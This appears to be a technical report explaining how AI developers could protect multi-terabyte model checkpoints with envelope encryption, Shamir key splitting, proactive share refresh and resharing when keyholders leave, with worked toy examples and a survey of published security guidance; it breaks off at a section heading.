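# Key rotation, share refresh and re-encryption for multi-terabyte AI model checkpoints

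## What is being protected, and which parts can be changed?

Key rotation means replacing a cryptographic key while the data it protects stays in use. For a company that trains large AI models, that data is above all the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, thieves would want the weights because they are the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into training, and because anyone with a copy needs only the model's architecture and suitable hardware to run it without restrictions.

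A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, sometimes with the extra state needed to resume training. An encrypted checkpoint is useless to a thief without the key, so encryption reduces the problem of guarding many terabytes to guarding a 32-byte key. That key has to stay secret for as long as any copy of the file exists, which may be years. In that time, staff can leave, attackers can break into machines, and encryption algorithms can become less secure.

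A developer can respond by changing the shares of a split key, the key that protects other keys, or the key that encrypts the file. The smallest of these changes moves a few kilobytes at most, and the largest moves tens of terabytes. The changes also guard against different losses, depending on how the shares, keys and file fit together.

### The file

Models commonly store each weight as a 2-byte number, so a model with one trillion weights takes up 2 TB. A checkpoint from which training can resume is much larger because it also includes data kept by the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. The optimizer typically keeps two running averages for each weight, at 4 bytes each. It also keeps a more precise 4-byte "master" copy of the weight, because rounding to 2 bytes would erase many of its small adjustments. The whole checkpoint therefore takes up 2 + 8 + 4 =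 14 bytes per weight, or 14 TB for the same model.

Published sizes agree fairly well. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, added checkpointing to version 2.0 of its MLPerf Storage test. It based the model sizes on Meta's Llama 3 family and extrapolated one larger size. The checkpoints are 105 GB for 8 billion parameters, 912 GB for 70 billion, 5.29 TB for 405 billion and 15 TB for one trillion, or 13 to 15 bytes per parameter. Part of the spread may come from units. If a "GB" here means 2³⁰ bytes (the benchmark reports its speeds in binary gigabytes), the smallest checkpoint is 14.1 bytes per parameter, of which 12.1 are optimizer state and 2 are weights. These are benchmark files, not any company's own checkpoints, but they make 2 TB and 14 TB reasonable figures for the example checkpoint used from here on.

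The optimizer state needs the same protection as the weights. It normally includes the master copy of the weights, so someone who steals only that part of the checkpoint still has the model, at higher precision. A thief who can read the unencrypted weights may also need to take much less than 2 TB. RAND advises developers to assume that 4 bits of each weight are enough for good performance, which would be 0.5 TB in the example, and warns that even a quarter of some models' weights might carry dangerous capabilities.

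Training also produces many checkpoints, because large runs fail often. Meta counted 419 failures in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators (specialised computing chips). MLCommons estimates from such figures that a cluster of that size should save a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes, or 155 a day. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators should save one every minute and a half, or 967 a day. For a trillion-parameter model, that means writing more than 14 petabytes a day. Developers soon overwrite most of these files, so only the few they keep, as milestones or for deployment, need keys that last.

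### The data key and the wrapping key

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble data. The usual choice is AES with a 256-bit (32-byte) key, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many for anyone to search. In this report, the data key is the symmetric key that encrypts the checkpoint file.

Encryption alone hides a file's content but doesn't show whether anyone has altered it. In some common modes, an attacker who flips one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of a weight, and decryption produces no error. Authenticated encryption detects such changes with a tag, a short value that the software computes from the key and the encrypted data. The software recomputes the tag during decryption and rejects the data if the two values differ. In GCM, a widely used authenticated mode of AES, a single encryption can cover at most about 64 GiB. Software therefore has to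 split the 14 TB checkpoint into at least 204 segments, each with its own tag, and must also authenticate their order so that an attacker cannot reorder them without being detected.

Envelope encryption makes it manageable for a developer with thousands of checkpoints to look after thousands of data keys. The software picks a random data key and encrypts the file with it. It then encrypts the data key under a second key, the wrapping key, which is never used on the file itself. It stores the encrypted data key in a small record called the header and wipes the plain data key from memory. To open the file later, an authorised machine has the header decrypted ("unwrapped") and uses the recovered data key to decrypt the file.

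With AES-GCM, a header can be as small as 60 bytes: 32 for the encrypted data key, 12 for a number used only once (the nonce), and 16 for the authentication tag. Headers for all 967 checkpoints from a day on the largest cluster would total about 58 kB.

A wrapping key can stay inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses its keys without releasing them. The HSM takes in the header and returns the data key, which must then be in a machine's memory whenever that machine decrypts the checkpoint. Over several years, many machines may do this, and any of them could leak the data key.

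### The shares and the keyholders

A single wrapping key is hard to store safely. If only one copy exists, a hardware fault can make every checkpoint unreadable, but if there are many copies, a thief needs to find only one. Cutting the key into pieces does not help much. If a 256-bit key is cut into three pieces, any two holders who conspire have only about 85 bits left to guess, and if one piece is lost, the honest holders must guess as many bits to recover the key.

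In k-of-n sharing, a developer splits a key into n shares and gives one to each keyholder, which can be a person or a machine. Any k shares can be used to rebuild or use the key, while fewer than k reveal nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1, just as two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. The developer picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is the key, and gives each keyholder its value at a different point.

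Take a 3-of-5 split with toy numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The key is 6 and the two random coefficients are 4 and 3:

f(x) = 6 + 4x + 3x² (mod 17)

The five shares are f(1) = 13, f(2) = 9, f(3) = 11, f(4) = 2 and f(5) = 16. Suppose that keyholders 1, 2 and 3 come together. A standard formula, Lagrange interpolation, gives the weights with which to combine their shares into the value at zero, and for these three points the weights are 3, −3 and 1:

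3 × 13 − 3 × 9 + 1 × 11 = 23 = 6 (mod 17)

Keyholders 1 and 2 learn nothing about the key by combining their two shares. For each of the 17 possible keys, exactly one polynomial of this degree passes through that key at zero and through both shares. Because the developer drew the coefficients at random, all 17 keys remain equally likely, however much computing power the pair has. Real systems replace 17 with a prime larger than any 256-bit key, and each share is about as long as the key.

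In the running example, the developer splits the wrapping key 3-of-5 among keyholders at different sites, so any three shares can rebuild it. The developer can lose two shares and still recover the key, and a thief needs more than two to get it. If the keyholders send three shares to one machine to rebuild the key, that machine briefly holds the whole secret. Some schemes avoid this weakness by letting each keyholder compute with its own share and combining only the results.

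### The four possible changes

The shares can also change while the key stays the same, because many different polynomials have that key as their value at zero. Moving from one of these polynomials to another gives every keyholder a new share of the same key. Similarly, the wrapping key can change while the data key it encrypts stays the same. Replacing the keyholders is a separate, fourth kind of change.

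| Change | What it alters | What it leaves alone | Data moved for the 14 TB checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share refresh | All five shares | Keyholders, wrapping key, data key, header, file | A few kilobytes at most, between keyholders |
| Replacing keyholders (resharing) | The set of keyholders, their shares and, if the developer wishes, the threshold | Wrapping key, data key, header, file | A few kilobytes at most, from old keyholders to new |
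| Rewrapping | Wrapping key, its shares, header | Data key, file | A 60-byte header, plus the new shares |
| Full re-encryption | Data key, header, every encrypted byte of the file | The weights themselves and, if the developer wishes, the wrapping key | 14 TB read and 14 TB written |

For a checkpoint that contains only weights, the last entry falls to 2 TB each way and the other three stay the same. Even 28 TB of traffic is small compared with what a large training cluster writes in an hour. Full re-encryption is burdensome because the developer must repeat it for every checkpoint it has kept, and usually must trust some machine with the decrypted weights during the process.

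The change a developer needs depends on what has leaked, not on how much work the change takes, because a change at one layer does nothing about a leak further down. If an attacker has stolen two of the five shares, a refresh makes those two unusable with any newer share, so the attacker has to start over. A refresh does not stop an attacker who has already rebuilt the wrapping key. The developer then has to rewrap the data key under a new wrapping key, which is too late if the attacker has already unwrapped the data key. Full re-encryption replaces a stolen data key, but only for the new file. The stolen key still opens any old copy or backup.

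### What is public about current practice

Most public material on this subject is recommendations to developers. Later work builds on RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including staff of frontier AI companies and national security personnel, and described five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The requirements for encryption and keys accumulate from one level to the next.

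| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds on encryption and keys |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption, on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 256-bit encryption in storage, all keys in a key management system, authentication before decryption |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Separate machines for keys, shared with no less secure application |
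| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A key generated in a trusted execution environment and stored nowhere else |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No recovery route for a lost key |

A trusted execution environment is a region of a processor that the rest of the computer cannot inspect. RAND wants the code inside it to decrypt the weights, run the model and release only the model's answers. This makes sense for a copy in daily use, since the developer can load a fresh copy if the hardware fails. It works badly for a long-lived archive, because a checkpoint whose only key is in one processor lasts only as long as that processor. The SL5 rule makes this problem worse, because under it the data behind a lost key "are lost forever".

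RAND does not propose key sharing, but it seems a natural answer because it still works if some keyholders are lost and creates no back door around the rest. Five shares arguably would not count as a forbidden "alternative access" route if the keyholders are the only way in, though this is a matter of interpretation. RAND offered its levels for calibration, not as a standard, and its experts agreed far less about SL4 and SL5 than about the first two levels.

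RAND's later *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is broader, covering AI systems of every kind, and less specific about keys. Its controls for weights include encryption at rest and in transit, hardware-based encryption for stored weights, integrity checks by hashes and digital signatures, and regular backups. Key splitting is not on this list either.

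Government advice has mostly concerned where to keep the key. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, told operators to encrypt weights at rest and keep the keys in a hardware security module (HSM), ready for decryption on demand. Signatories to the EU AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) commit to encrypting unreleased model parameters in transport and storage "as appropriate", with at least 256-bit security. They keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module rather than an HSM; this is a security chip that normally belongs to one computer. They also commit to decrypting the parameters only into non-persistent memory and to keeping a registry of every device and location that stores them. The registry may be the most useful of these measures for a full re-encryption, since a developer cannot re-encrypt a copy it has lost track of.

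The most demanding proposal is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. It would put a key store inside the AI accelerator, where the host computer cannot reach it. Weights would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator would decrypt them. These keys are for moving and using a model, so an archived checkpoint would still need a key that outlives any one chip. The draft also calls for two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, and for encrypted physical media whenever a transfer out of the protected zone exceeds its bandwidth limit. Each disk used for such a transfer is another encrypted copy with a key to manage.

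Developers disclose less. In a May 2025 report on ASL-3, a tier of its safeguards for more dangerous models, Anthropic described two-party control over access to weights. An employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorisation from a second person, and the permission expires automatically. The report lists encryption among its standard network and access measures but does not specify the cipher, how keys are layered or who holds them.

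Two-party control and a 2-of-n key split both require two people, but they enforce that requirement differently. In an approval system, software checks that two people have agreed and then releases the access, so an attacker who takes over that software, or an administrator who can reconfigure it, may not need the second person. A split key has no such check to bypass, because the key cannot be reconstructed from fewer than k shares. This difference matters for insiders who already have access to systems that process weights, or who can request it for a limited time, a threat that Anthropic placed outside the scope of ASL-3. It also affects which rows of the first table apply. A developer that keeps its whole wrapping key in an HSM has no shares to refresh, so when an employee leaves, it closes that person's account.

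The 3-of-5 split in the running example is a design that an AI developer could adopt, but neither Anthropic's account of its security measures nor RAND's recommendations describe a developer that splits the keys to its weights among several keyholders. This is only weak evidence that nobody does, because Anthropic is one company and a developer that follows RAND's advice for SL4 would treat the details of its weight security as sensitive and not publish them.

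## How can key shares be refreshed without changing the key?

An attacker must steal several shares to recover a split key, but can steal them over any length of time if the shares never change. Suppose a developer splits the wrapping key 3-of-5 and doesn't change the shares for five years. An attacker copies one keyholder's share in the first year, another's in the third and another's in the fifth. The attacker can then recover the key, despite never controlling more than one machine at once. Refreshing the shares between thefts prevents this, because old shares can't be combined with new ones.

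### The mobile adversary

Cryptographers call this attacker a mobile adversary. It breaks into different keyholders at different times and keeps what each break-in reveals. Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) introduced the idea in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* to model computer viruses, which spread to new machines while administrators clean the old ones. In their model, the attacker can infect a constant fraction of the machines at any moment and, over time, all of them.

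Ostrovsky and Yung describe the attacker as having a fixed number of pebbles to place on machines. In each round the attacker can move them anywhere, and sees and controls everything on a machine with a pebble. Removing a pebble represents detecting an infection, after which the machine reboots, loads a clean program from read-only memory and starts with fresh randomness. Without fresh randomness, the attacker could predict every "random" number the cleaned machine draws. A keyholder running as a virtual machine could have this problem if an administrator restores it from a snapshot that includes the state of its random number generator.

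The machines must also be able to erase parts of their memory. Ostrovsky and Yung consider protection against a mobile adversary impossible without erasure, because an attacker who breaks in late would also find all the earlier shares.

Their paper also contains the first scheme of this kind, according to *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited* (Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues, 2014). The machines jointly draw a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero, add its values to their shares, and erase the old shares. They do this using general-purpose secure computation, which requires a lot of computation and communication. The version that later work builds on needs only a few messages per keyholder.

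### One refresh, step by step

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) divides the life of a key into epochs, such as days or weeks, and refreshes the shares at the start of each. An attacker then has to collect k shares within a single epoch. For a secret that must last five years, a weekly refresh cuts the time an attacker has to do this from five years to one week.

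In a k-of-n split, every keyholder does the following:

1. It draws k − 1 random coefficients and uses them to form a polynomial with no constant term, so that its value at zero is zero.
2. It privately sends each other keyholder the polynomial's value at that keyholder's point, and keeps the value at its own.
3. It adds the n values it now has, its own included, to its old share.
4. It erases the old share and all the working values.

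The key is the sharing polynomial's value at zero. The keyholders have added only polynomials that equal zero there, so the key does not change. Nobody rebuilds the key during the refresh.

For example, in a 2-of-3 scheme modulo 101, the key is 42 and the original polynomial is 42 + 17x. The three keyholders draw 5x, 12x and 13x.

| | Keyholder 1 | Keyholder 2 | Keyholder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 59 | 76 | 93 |
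| Value from keyholder 1 (5x) | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Value from keyholder 2 (12x) | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Value from keyholder 3 (13x) | 13 | 26 | 39 |
| New share (mod 101) | 89 | 35 | 82 |

Together the keyholders have added 30x, so the new shares lie on 42 + 47x. To rebuild the key from shares 1 and 2, Lagrange interpolation doubles the first and subtracts the second:

Old shares: 2 × 59 − 76 = 42

New shares: 2 × 89 − 35 = 143 = 42 (mod 101)

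Old share 1 with new share 2: 2 × 59 − 35 = 83

The mixed result is off by twice the change in slope, giving 42 − 2 × 30 = −18, which is 83 modulo 101. An attacker who missed the refresh does not know that the slope changed by 30. Each of the 101 possible keys is consistent with the two stolen shares for exactly one change in slope, so the attacker learns nothing about the key.

Every keyholder contributes to the polynomial so that the total is random as long as at least one of them draws its coefficients honestly. If a single machine generated the whole polynomial, an attacker who broke into it at the right moment could convert every old share into a new one.

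Herzberg and colleagues state that if all keyholders follow the protocol, any k of the new shares rebuild the key, and an attacker who never has k shares from the same epoch learns nothing about it. The guarantee against the attacker holds regardless of their computing power, provided that the values travel in perfect secrecy. In practice, keyholders encrypt the values, so the guarantee is only as strong as that encryption.

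### Catching a keyholder that cheats

An attacker who controls a single keyholder can also make it send wrong values, which can destroy the key. Suppose keyholder 2 deals 1 + 12x instead of 12x. The new shares would be consistent with one another, but they would be shares of 43 instead of 42. Once the keyholders had erased their old shares, nobody could open a header encrypted under 42.

The remedy is verifiable secret sharing, in which a dealer publishes commitments, which are values that fix its coefficients without revealing them. Herzberg and colleagues present their protocol using Paul Feldman's scheme. The dealer raises a public number g to the power of each coefficient, modulo a large prime p, and publishes the results. Recovering a coefficient from them means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which is infeasible for ordinary computers when p is large enough. Anyone can still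 check a value against the published numbers, because multiplying powers of g adds their exponents.

For arithmetic modulo 101, a suitable toy choice is p = 607 and g = 64, whose powers repeat after 101 steps. Keyholder 2, dealing 12x, publishes 64¹² = 247 (mod 607). Keyholder 3 receives the value 36 and compares two numbers:

64³⁶ = 448 and 247³ = 448 (mod 607)

They match. If keyholder 2 had dealt 1 + 12x, keyholder 3 would have received 37, and 64³⁷ is 143, which would fail the check. The check includes no constant term, so it fails for any polynomial whose constant term is not zero.

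In the full protocol, each keyholder broadcasts its commitments and the encrypted values in one signed message. The others check what they receive and broadcast either an acceptance or an accusation. If all of them accept, they update their shares.

Accusations need checking too, because a corrupted keyholder can make false ones. Some faults are visible to everyone, such as a wrong epoch number, two conflicting signed messages from one sender, or no message at all. But only the recipient can see that an encrypted value is wrong, so the accused keyholder must publish that value and the randomness used to encrypt it. Everyone can then repeat the encryption, compare the result with the original broadcast, and run the check on the value. If the encryption matches and the value passes, the accusation was false; otherwise, the accused is at fault. The attacker learns nothing new from the published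 value, because it already controls either the accuser or the accused.

All honest keyholders end up with the same list of cheats. They leave the cheats' polynomials out of the sum and alert the administrators, who can reboot the machines. Herzberg and colleagues state that if up to k − 1 keyholders cheat, any k honest keyholders can still rebuild the original key from their new shares. Their paper is an extended abstract and omits the proofs.

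Feldman's scheme publishes g to the power of the wrapping key, which reveals some information about the key, such as its last bit. Herzberg and colleagues say that Torben Pedersen's commitments avoid this leak, since they hide their contents whatever the attacker's computing power. They look like the better choice for a checkpoint that must stay secret for many years, because a large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm and recover the key from Feldman's public number.

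An attacker who stores the encrypted values from every refresh and later breaks the encryption can convert shares from one epoch into shares from another. The keyholders should therefore encrypt these values with a method that resists quantum computers.

### Lost shares and stale communication keys

An attacker may want to destroy the key rather than learn it. A 3-of-5 split survives the loss of two shares, but if the attacker corrupts a different share each year and nobody notices, the key can't be recovered after the third year.

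Each keyholder stores a list of public fingerprints, one for each current share, and uses the published commitments to update it at each refresh. A share's fingerprint is g raised to the power of that share. Before the next refresh, all keyholders broadcast their lists and treat the majority version as correct. If a keyholder's entry for its own share differs from the majority version, its share needs to be restored.

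The others cannot simply send it their shares, because it could then compute the key. Instead they hide their shares behind random polynomials that are zero at the point of the missing share. Suppose that keyholder 3 loses its new share, 82. Keyholder 1 draws 4(x − 3) and keyholder 2 draws 7(x − 3), and they exchange values as in a refresh. The sum, 11(x − 3), is −22 at point 1 and −11 at point 2, so they send keyholder 3 these numbers:

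89 − 22 = 67 and 35 − 11 = 24

The line through these two points has the value −19 at point 3, which is 82 modulo 101, so keyholder 3 has its share back. At zero the line has the value 9, a random number unrelated to the key.

All of this relies on private, authenticated messages, so the keys that protect those messages also need replacing. Otherwise, an attacker who steals a keyholder's private communication key could read that keyholder's messages and impersonate it in every later epoch. In the 1995 protocol, each keyholder generates a new key pair at every refresh and signs the new public key with the old private key. An attacker who has the old private key but has lost control of the machine can still sign a fake public key. The real keyholder also signs one, so everyone sees two validly signed keys from one sender and knows that something is wrong. The administrators then reboot the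 machine, which generates another key pair, and install its new public key on all the other machines.

*Proactive Secret Sharing with Constant Communication* (Falk, Noble and Rabin, 2023) instead uses a hardware signing device, such as a YubiKey or the Secure Enclave in Apple devices. The device signs anything for whoever controls the machine but never releases its own key. An attacker could still have it sign public keys in advance. To prevent that, each keyholder sends its partner a fresh random challenge, and the partner's device signs the new public key together with the challenge. Signatures made in advance fail because they cannot contain the right challenge. This seems a good fit for an AI developer, whose keyholder machines could easily include such hardware.

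### What the protocol assumes

The complete protocol renews the communication keys, then repairs lost shares, then refreshes all shares. Herzberg and colleagues state that it keeps the key secret and recoverable if the attacker controls at most k − 1 keyholders in each epoch and k − 1 is less than half of the total. In the running example, the attacker can control up to two of the five keyholders, which leaves the three honest keyholders needed to rebuild the key.

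A keyholder that the attacker controls during a refresh counts as corrupted in both the old epoch and the new one. The 2-of-3 example shows why. An attacker inside keyholder 1 during the refresh sees the values 5, 12 and 13. Each value lies on a straight line through zero and so determines that line. The attacker can add the three lines to get 30x, and use it to convert old shares into new ones. If the attacker had already stolen keyholder 2's old share, 76, adding 60 would give its new share, 35. But the attacker would then have two old shares, 59 and 76, and could have computed the key without the refresh.

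The rule assumes that every break-in exposes everything a party holds. *Leakage-Resilient Computation via Matrix Refreshing* (2026) instead studies an attacker who sees the output of a chosen function of everything a party holds during a refresh, including its old and new shares. However, its storage protocol has only two parties.

The refresh protects the key only if keyholders also succeed in erasing their old shares. If keyholders 1 and 2 both keep theirs on disk after the refresh, an attacker can break into one machine this month and the other next year, find 59 and 76, and compute 42.

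A refresh also does not remove an intruder. Someone who keeps access to two of the five keyholders gets two new shares at every refresh, and needs only one more from the same epoch to reconstruct the key. The protocol assumes that administrators remove intruders, for instance by rebooting a machine from a clean copy of its software. It can detect wrong values sent during a refresh, but not an intruder who only reads. A cautious developer would reboot every keyholder this way at each refresh, even if nothing looked suspicious.

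According to Herzberg and colleagues, the administrators need to be trusted only to install the correct programs and public keys, and they never see a secret. That may still be too much trust for a developer worried about insiders. One person who can install software on three of the five machines can collect three shares, however often the keyholders refresh them. Splitting the key protects against insiders only if different people administer the machines.

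The scheme also assumes that all keyholders share a clock and a broadcast channel that delivers every message to all of them at once. An attacker can listen and send messages but cannot block or alter those of an honest keyholder. Every keyholder also has to be online for each refresh. A share printed on paper and locked in a safe becomes useless at the next refresh, because nobody has added the new values to it. People can still be keyholders, but each would need a machine to take part on their behalf, and access to that machine would have to be protected.

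### How much data a refresh moves

In a 3-of-5 refresh, each of the five keyholders sends four values of about 32 bytes, or 640 bytes in total. Commitments, encryption and signatures raise this to roughly 3 kB if the keyholders use elliptic curves, which allow the same mathematics with smaller numbers. The total grows with the square of the number of keyholders, so ten keyholders would exchange 90 values instead of 20.

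A refresh transfers the same few kilobytes whether it is for 2 TB of weights, a 14 TB training checkpoint, or a thousand checkpoints whose data keys are all encrypted under the same wrapping key.

This is true only because the developer splits a key and not the file. If each keyholder held a share of the 14 TB file, each share would also be 14 TB, and a refresh would take 20 transfers of that size, or 280 TB in total. *Using Byzantine Quorum Systems to Manage Confidential Data* warns that renewing shares of bulk data uses substantial resources and can cause significant downtime. The standard solution is to encrypt the data under a short key and split only that key into shares, which *Distributed Randomness from Approximate Agreement* (2022) recommends for any long string. Envelope encryption already does this for checkpoints.

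### Refreshing over slow or hostile networks

The shared clock is a weak point, because an attacker may be able to delay messages without breaking into anything. If an honest keyholder's message arrives after the deadline, the others will treat that keyholder as faulty. Asynchronous protocols set no deadlines within a refresh, and Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse designed one for this reason in *APSS* (2005). Their protocol tolerates some denial-of-service attacks that protocols with deadlines cannot.

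Protocols that don't rely on deadlines usually need more keyholders. Without deadlines, a keyholder cannot tell a slow message from one that will never come. If up to t of the n keyholders may be corrupted, it must therefore proceed after receiving n − t messages. Up to t of these may be false, and the true ones must outnumber them, so n − 2t > t, which means at least 3t + 1 keyholders. To tolerate two corrupted keyholders, the developer would need seven, whereas the 1995 protocol needs five. Some later designs avoid the steps that impose this limit and again need only an honest majority.

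Falk and colleagues compare the overhead of their protocol with that of earlier ones. The table below also includes an asynchronous protocol from 2002 that refreshes shares by having each keyholder split its own share among the others.

| Protocol | Traffic per keyholder | Keyholders needed for t corrupted | For t = 2 | Needs deadlines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herzberg and colleagues | Proportional to n | 2t + 1 | 5 | Yes |
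| Asynchronous protocol of 2002 | Proportional to n³ | 3t + 1 | 7 | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Exponential in n | 3t + 1 | 7 | No |
| Falk and colleagues | Independent of n | More than 2t² | More than 8 | Yes |

Falk and colleagues keep traffic constant by having each keyholder communicate with a fixed number of neighbours instead of with everyone. In the simplest version, the shares add up to the key. At each refresh, a keyholder splits its share into random pieces, sends one to each neighbour, and adds up the pieces it receives to form its new share. An expander graph, a network that is well connected despite having few links, determines each keyholder's neighbours. The key stays secret as long as some chain of honest keyholders, one per epoch, passes pieces along from the first epoch to the last. The attacker sees nothing on that chain, and what it does see is consistent with every possible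 key.

This approach would suit a network of thousands of machines but would save nothing for a developer with five keyholders, because each keyholder needs many neighbours. To keep the key secret from an attacker who controls 40% of the keyholders, each needs 22 neighbours, and this version does not stop a malicious keyholder from corrupting the key. A companion protocol that protects only against corruption requires 88 neighbours to withstand an attacker who controls 10%. The version in the table combines the two and tolerates far fewer corrupted keyholders.

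Growth rates are a poor guide to speed in any case. In *Asynchronous Verifiable and Complete Secret Sharing*, Bruneau-Queyreix, Zivojinovic and colleagues (2026) implemented seven protocols of the kind asynchronous refreshes rely on in the same software framework. They found that the number of messages alone predicted latency poorly. Some protocols that were fast when everything went well lost that advantage when they had to recover from faults.

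*Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy et al., 2016) relaxes a different condition, that a majority of keyholders be honest. If the key must stay secret from an attacker who controls more than half of the keyholders, rebuilding it must take more shares than the honest minority has. Such an attacker cannot read the key but can make it unrecoverable. Losing the key to a checkpoint that was expensive to train may be as bad as having the checkpoint stolen.

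The 1995 protocol seems adequate for five machines that one company runs on its own network. A refresh takes seconds, so the company can set deadlines of an hour or more, and it would probably notice an attacker who blocked a keyholder for that long. A refresh that stops halfway is a greater risk than such an attack.

### Making every keyholder switch together

Suppose a fault interrupts a 3-of-5 refresh. Two keyholders have switched to their new shares and erased the old ones, two still have only their old shares, and the fifth is down. Neither the old set nor the new set has three available shares, so nobody can rebuild the key unless the keyholders can finish the exchange.

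A recent design deals with this transition in detail. Sharma and Srivastava (2026), in *PIVOT*, describe a service in which several servers jointly apply a secret key to a client's input without seeing the input. Data stored by the service depends on that key, so the key has to stay the same for years. PIVOT refreshes its shares much as the 1995 protocol does, with random polynomials that are zero at zero and commitments to their coefficients. It then adds a four-stage switch from one epoch to the next, shown here for a 3-of-5 split:

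1. PROPOSE: a leader, a role that rotates among the servers, broadcasts a signed certificate containing the new epoch number and the commitments to the new shares. Each server compares it with its own results.
2. PREPARE: every server that agrees broadcasts a signed statement naming that certificate.
3. COMMIT: a server that has received three such statements broadcasts a signed commitment to the switch but continues to use its old share.
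4. ACTIVATE: a server that has received three commitments starts using its new share and then erases the old one.

The servers need not switch at the same instant. Each request names one epoch and its certificate, and a server in a different epoch refuses it, so no request mixes old and new shares. The servers keep answering requests with their old shares through the first three stages. A request fails and has to be repeated only if it reaches some servers before they activate the new epoch and others afterwards. In the modulo-101 example, the epoch check would prevent a machine from calculating 83 and trying to open a header with it.

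The rule does not depend on what the service computes, so a developer could use it for a wrapping key. PIVOT as a whole is further from use because its servers must prove that they applied the right share, and Sharma and Srivastava acknowledge that a practically efficient proof system for this may not exist yet. The underlying refresh is easier to reuse. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026) includes a share refresh for a split signing key in ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers.

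PIVOT can accept three signatures out of five only because it assumes a broadcast that delivers the same message to everyone. Without one, a corrupted leader could send one certificate to two honest servers and a different one to the third. If the leader and a second corrupted server signed both, each certificate could collect three signatures, and the honest servers would end up in two incompatible epochs. Requiring four signatures would prevent this, but two silent servers could then block every refresh.

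The order of steps also determines when a keyholder can safely erase its old share. PIVOT's servers keep their old shares until activation, because erasing them earlier could destroy the key if the transition then failed. In the protocol of Falk and colleagues, a keyholder erases its old share after sending out the pieces and before receiving new ones, so it never holds both the old and new shares. That order is safe only if the network reliably delivers every piece. For a key that protects checkpoints, PIVOT's order seems wiser, since briefly holding both shares is a smaller risk than losing the key.

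PIVOT's order has its own weakness. Three commitments are enough to activate a new epoch, so two servers that were offline may still hold their old shares. An attacker who stole one share in the old epoch could get the three needed by breaking into those two servers before they catch up. A developer should therefore consider a refresh complete only when all five keyholders confirm that they have erased their old shares.

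## How is a departed keyholder's share made useless?

When a keyholder leaves, the developer cannot check whether they kept a copy of their share. The remaining keyholders can partially solve this by refreshing their shares without the departed keyholder, whose old share then cannot be combined with their new ones. But each departure shrinks the group. In the 3-of-5 split of the running example, two departures leave three keyholders, who must all be available whenever someone needs a checkpoint, and a third departure makes the key unrecoverable.

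The developer therefore needs replacements and may also want a different threshold. Rebuilding the wrapping key on one machine and splitting it again would provide both, but that machine would hold the whole key. Resharing moves the key to a new group without rebuilding it.

### Handing the same key to a new group

Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, gave a general method. One of their motives was organisations that decide by majority, such as the United Nations, where the threshold has to rise as members join. For a key split by Shamir's method, it has three steps:

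1. Each of k old keyholders treats its own share as a secret and splits it among the new group, using a fresh random polynomial whose degree fits the new threshold.
2. Each new keyholder combines the k pieces it receives, using the same Lagrange weights that would combine the old shares into the key. The result is its new share.
3. The old keyholders erase their old shares and every piece they sent.

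The weights depend only on which old keyholders take part, so anyone can work them out beforehand.

In the 2-of-3 example modulo 101, keyholders 1, 2 and 3 hold 89, 35 and 82 after the refresh, and the key is 42. Keyholder 3 now leaves and keyholder 4 joins. Keyholders 1 and 2, whose weights are 2 and −1, split their shares with the polynomials 89 + 10x and 35 + 7x.

| | New keyholder 1 | New keyholder 2 | New keyholder 4 |
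|---|---|---|---|
| Piece from old keyholder 1 (89 + 10x) | 99 | 8 | 28 |
| Piece from old keyholder 2 (35 + 7x) | 42 | 49 | 63 |
| New share: 2 × first piece − second piece (mod 101) | 55 | 68 | 94 |

The new shares lie on the line 2(89 + 10x) − (35 + 7x), which is 42 + 13x modulo 101. Its value at zero is 2 × 89 − 35, the same calculation that would rebuild the key from the old shares. Nobody carries out that calculation, because each new keyholder sees only one point on each of the lines 89 + 10x and 35 + 7x. Any two new keyholders can still recover the key. For example, keyholders 2 and 4 get 2 × 68 − 94 = 42.

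Suppose that the departed keyholder 3 kept 82 and later persuades keyholder 4 to hand over 94. The weights for points 3 and 4 are 4 and −3:

4 × 82 − 3 × 94 = 46

The pair cannot correct the error either. For each of the 101 possible keys, one old line passes through 82 at point 3 and one new line passes through 94 at point 4, so every key remains possible. *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems* (Wong, Wang and Wing, 2002) proves that, for any thresholds, old and new shares together do not determine the key if each group is one share short of its threshold. In a 3-of-5 split, someone could hold two old shares and two new ones and still be unable to compute the key.

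Keyholder 3's share became useless because keyholders 1 and 2 erased theirs. Keyholder 3 took no part, so the developer needs no cooperation from someone who left on bad terms. Desmedt and Jajodia worked out that at least n − k + 1 old keyholders (three in a 3-of-5 split) must erase their shares, which leaves at most k − 1 old shares. Everyone who erases a share must also erase the pieces they dealt, because the pieces 28 and 63 are enough to compute keyholder 4's new share.

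In a handover from one 3-of-5 group to another, three old keyholders each send five pieces of about 32 bytes, for a total of about 480 bytes before commitments, encryption and signatures.

### Checking that the old keyholders dealt their real shares

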